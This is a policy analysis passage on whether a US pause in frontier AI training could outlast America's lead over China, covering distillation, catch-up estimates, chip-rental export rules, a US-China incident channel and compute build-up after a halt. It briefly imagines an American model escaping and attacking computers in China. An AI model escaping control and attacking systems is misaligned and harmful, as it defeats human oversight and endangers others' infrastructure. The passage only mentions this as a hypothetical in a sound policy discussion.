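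None of these measures stops a company from buying conversations that other people have had with a model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) describes this as much harder to stop than direct attacks. Providers also can't monitor the users of an open-weight model. The advisory lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, among the models that Moonshot distilled.

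A halt could make it cheaper to copy models through distillation if an external-inference minimum led companies to cut prices and loosen usage limits. A company could limit the damage by selling the public only models that Chinese developers had nearly matched and keeping stronger ones for customers whose identity it had checked. Most people would still have a useful service, though some would lose access to the best model.

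### How large the American lead is

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the US lead over China at about four to eight months. It also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Finke assumes a lead of around seven months, citing a 2026 analysis by Emberson.

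On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158, according to SCSP. SCSP's chart shows the best American model at about 142 in January 2025, so the top American score rose about 21 points in the 17 months before Fable 5's release. At that rate, the five-point gap between the two models equals about four months of progress.

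| Source | US lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months | The group's own judgement |
| Finke | About 7 months | Emberson's estimate, on the assumption that existing trends continue |
| SCSP's scores | About 4 months | A five-point gap, converted at the recent rate of progress |

These estimates are close, so the choice between them matters less than how fast China advances during a halt. The benchmarks also don't cover unreleased models, which both American and Chinese companies may have.

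### How long an American halt could last

If China kept improving at its present speed after American companies stopped, the halt could last only as long as their lead. China would probably slow down, though, because it would have no new American models to copy. It could still learn from the old ones until it had matched them.

A simple calculation shows how much this might matter. Suppose China now improves as fast as the United States and makes a share *a* of its progress on its own. The rest comes from copying, which includes distillation and the use of American algorithms. If the lead is *L* months and copying stops on the first day of the halt, China catches up after *L* ÷ *a* months. If the models stay available and the benefit of copying shrinks in proportion to the gap, China catches up after

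*L* ÷ (1 − *a*) × ln(1 ÷ *a*) months.

The table assumes that half of China's progress is its own.

| US lead | China keeps its present speed | Models stay available and copying helps less over time | All copying stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 5.5 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 9.7 months | 14 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 11 months | 16 months |

The result depends heavily on how much of its progress China is assumed to make on its own. If the share is 80%, a seven-month lead would last 7.8 months with continued access and 8.8 months without copying, so ending all copying would gain only a month. If the share is just 20%, the lead would last 14 months with continued access and 35 months without copying. A government considering taking models away from users to slow China down would need to know which case is closer to the truth, and the existing evidence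 is not enough to determine that.

The AI Futures Project's estimate of a year is near the optimistic end. Its proposed halt would let companies keep selling their models, so by the same formula, a six-month lead would last a year only if China made about a fifth of its progress on its own. That is possible if the US agencies are right that distillation is the core of China's strategy, but SCSP's caution about the benchmarks also applies here.

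All these figures give the time until China draws level. If the United States wanted to remain ahead, its companies would have to resume earlier, since training and testing a new model takes time. If they needed three months for that, and China would take seven months to close the lead, the halt could last only four months.

### The dispute over slowing down first

David Sacks and others in the technology industry argue that slowing down just lets adversaries catch up. When the heads of the American companies endorsed a slower pace in September, Berkowitz observed that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* makes a related argument about chips, that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid squandering it.

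Amodei accepts part of this objection. In a passage of his September essay that Berkowitz quotes, he says that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian states, and warns that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down more than that. He thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, but this limit allows less time than he hopes for. An American slowdown could provide two years only if China depended very heavily on copying or also slowed down.

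Slowing development instead of halting it would also use up the lead. If American companies worked at half speed and China kept its present speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months, compared with seven under a full halt. The United States would still have given up seven months of progress by the end, but its companies would have had new models to study during that time.

The AI Futures Project argues that an American halt would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer new algorithms to steal. It also thinks China might halt too, since it has its own reasons to want AI to be safe. If China did not halt and was about to take the lead, American companies could speed up again.

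The group's best argument is that American companies are far from being able to protect their models against a determined state. If they race to build a much more powerful model, China might steal it soon afterwards, which would erase a seven-month lead at once. The group suggests that slowing down while quickly improving security could even leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered most. This depends on companies doing the security work, because a halt without it would use up the lead and leave their models as easy to steal as before.

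Verification is also a reason to negotiate early. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh expects an agreement with China to become harder to verify as China builds its own chip industry and the world has many more chips to track. Marsh also discusses a plan to "burn the lead", in which the United States would build a lead of at least a year and then use it for automated alignment research. Marsh considers this much more dangerous than an agreement, since China might see the plan as a bid for dominance and escalate. The United States also does not appear to have a one-year lead.

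### The November rule on rented chips

The US government has limited the sale of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments, according to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026).

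Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or certain other countries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

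"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure used in export law. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At half speed, these could perform 10²⁴ operations, where the MIRI treaty's ban begins, in about two weeks, but a run of 10²⁶ would take about four years. The threshold makes it difficult to rent enough chips in one place for a large frontier run, but still allows a lot of distillation and smaller experiments. A company might also rent from several data centres, although the rule counts linked ones together.

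The rule could let an American halt last longer by slowing the part of China's progress that does not depend on copying. It does little to prevent distillation, because a company can question Claude from an ordinary computer. It also removes the special export category for model weights that the government created in January 2025 and later said it would not enforce.

The rule contributes less to a joint halt. It does not limit training by American companies, cover Chinese-made chips in China, or give inspectors access to data centres in either country. So far, China has been asked to give something up and has received nothing in return. However, suppliers and data-centre operators will have to learn more about who uses their chips, and that information could help inspectors if the two countries ever signed an agreement.

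### A channel for incidents

China and the United States have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. They announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. The White House said the dialogue would cover AI's risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, but its fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

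The Chinese account is almost the same. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported both the dialogue and the channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which differ mainly in that the White House refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council to "AI".

A channel between Washington and Beijing could be useful during an emergency. If an American model escaped and attacked computers in China, Washington could explain that it had not ordered the attack. It could also tell Beijing that American companies had stopped training and ask that Chinese companies do the same. But the agreement does not require either country to stop, and it gives neither a way to check whether the other has.

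Two months later, even the warning system was vague. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as serious or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, whose commentary EconoTimes cites, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

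Political support for anything more is weak. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Xi was more cautious about the technology than Trump, saying that AI must develop under human control. China has also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale. Chinese companies have made some promises, such as the testing pledge that seventeen of them signed in 2024 and Moonshot's principle on hacking ability, but neither is an offer to stop training.

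A joint halt would therefore need an agreement that does not yet exist. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular talks before a crisis, which the new dialogue could provide. That would be a modest start, but even slow progress toward a joint halt is worth having if the alternative is an American halt that lasts less than a year.

### Revenue and dependence

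A company that keeps its income from existing models has less reason to oppose a halt in its own country. Marsh expects leading AI companies to lobby hard against any agreement that makes them unplug chips, since they would lose their main source of revenue.

Marsh therefore wants governments to develop equipment that would restrict a data centre to running approved models. If the United States and China reached an agreement, an agency with a few thousand trained installers and auditors could fit the equipment. This would take preparation, but a halt that lets companies keep earning income should be much easier to pass than one that bankrupts them.

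The income from existing models might not last as long as the halt. If Chinese developers matched the American models after ten months, customers could switch to them, especially if they were cheaper. American companies would then have to cut their prices or lose business, and they would press the government to let them resume training just as the US lead was running out. A joint halt with China would avoid much of this pressure, because the Chinese models would not be improving either.

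As Barnett argues, a halt should meet less public resistance if it leaves current services running. But the more hospitals, schools and companies depend on those services, the harder it becomes to interrupt them, even if the model behind them turns out to be dangerous. A long halt with cheap access would probably increase this dependence.

During a halt, governments could require hospitals and other essential services to have a weaker model or a manual procedure ready, and to practise switching to it. A government could then withdraw a dangerous model without interrupting those services. The backups would also protect people from ordinary technical failures, so they would be worth having even if no model ever had to be withdrawn.

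### The jump when a halt ends

During a halt, companies can keep buying chips and thinking of better methods, then use them all at once when the halt ends. The AI Futures Project calls this build-up "dry tinder" and worries that it could make AI progress extremely fast after an international agreement collapses.

Continued access could add to the build-up because customers' payments would help finance new data centres. In the group's example, a company has 100 units of compute and uses 64 of them for capability research and training. If the company used all its chips for customers during a halt and tripled its total in a year, it would have 300 units when the halt ended. It could then put all 300 into development, almost five times the 64 it used before.

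If better methods had also doubled efficiency during that year, the 300 units would do the work of 600 at the old efficiency. The company could then go through a year's worth of improvement in a few months, though it might not get ahead of where it would have been without a halt. Researchers would have fewer intermediate models to test, and hospitals and software maintainers would have less time to adjust. A halt that ended this way could therefore be more dangerous than a steady slowdown of the same total length.

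Finke notes that a fixed end date encourages this build-up if companies are confident that governments will not renew the agreement. A moratorium on new chips would limit the build-up, though existing services would slowly lose capacity. In its plan for an international agreement, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to prevent the stored-up chips from causing a rapid takeoff. It thinks such measures matter less for a purely American halt, which would probably be too short for a large build-up.

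The US government should end a halt while some of the country's lead over China remains, because raising the training limit in steps takes time. If it waited until China had caught up, it would be under pressure to remove all the limits immediately. With a lead of seven months, it might stop development for three and use the other four to restart gradually.
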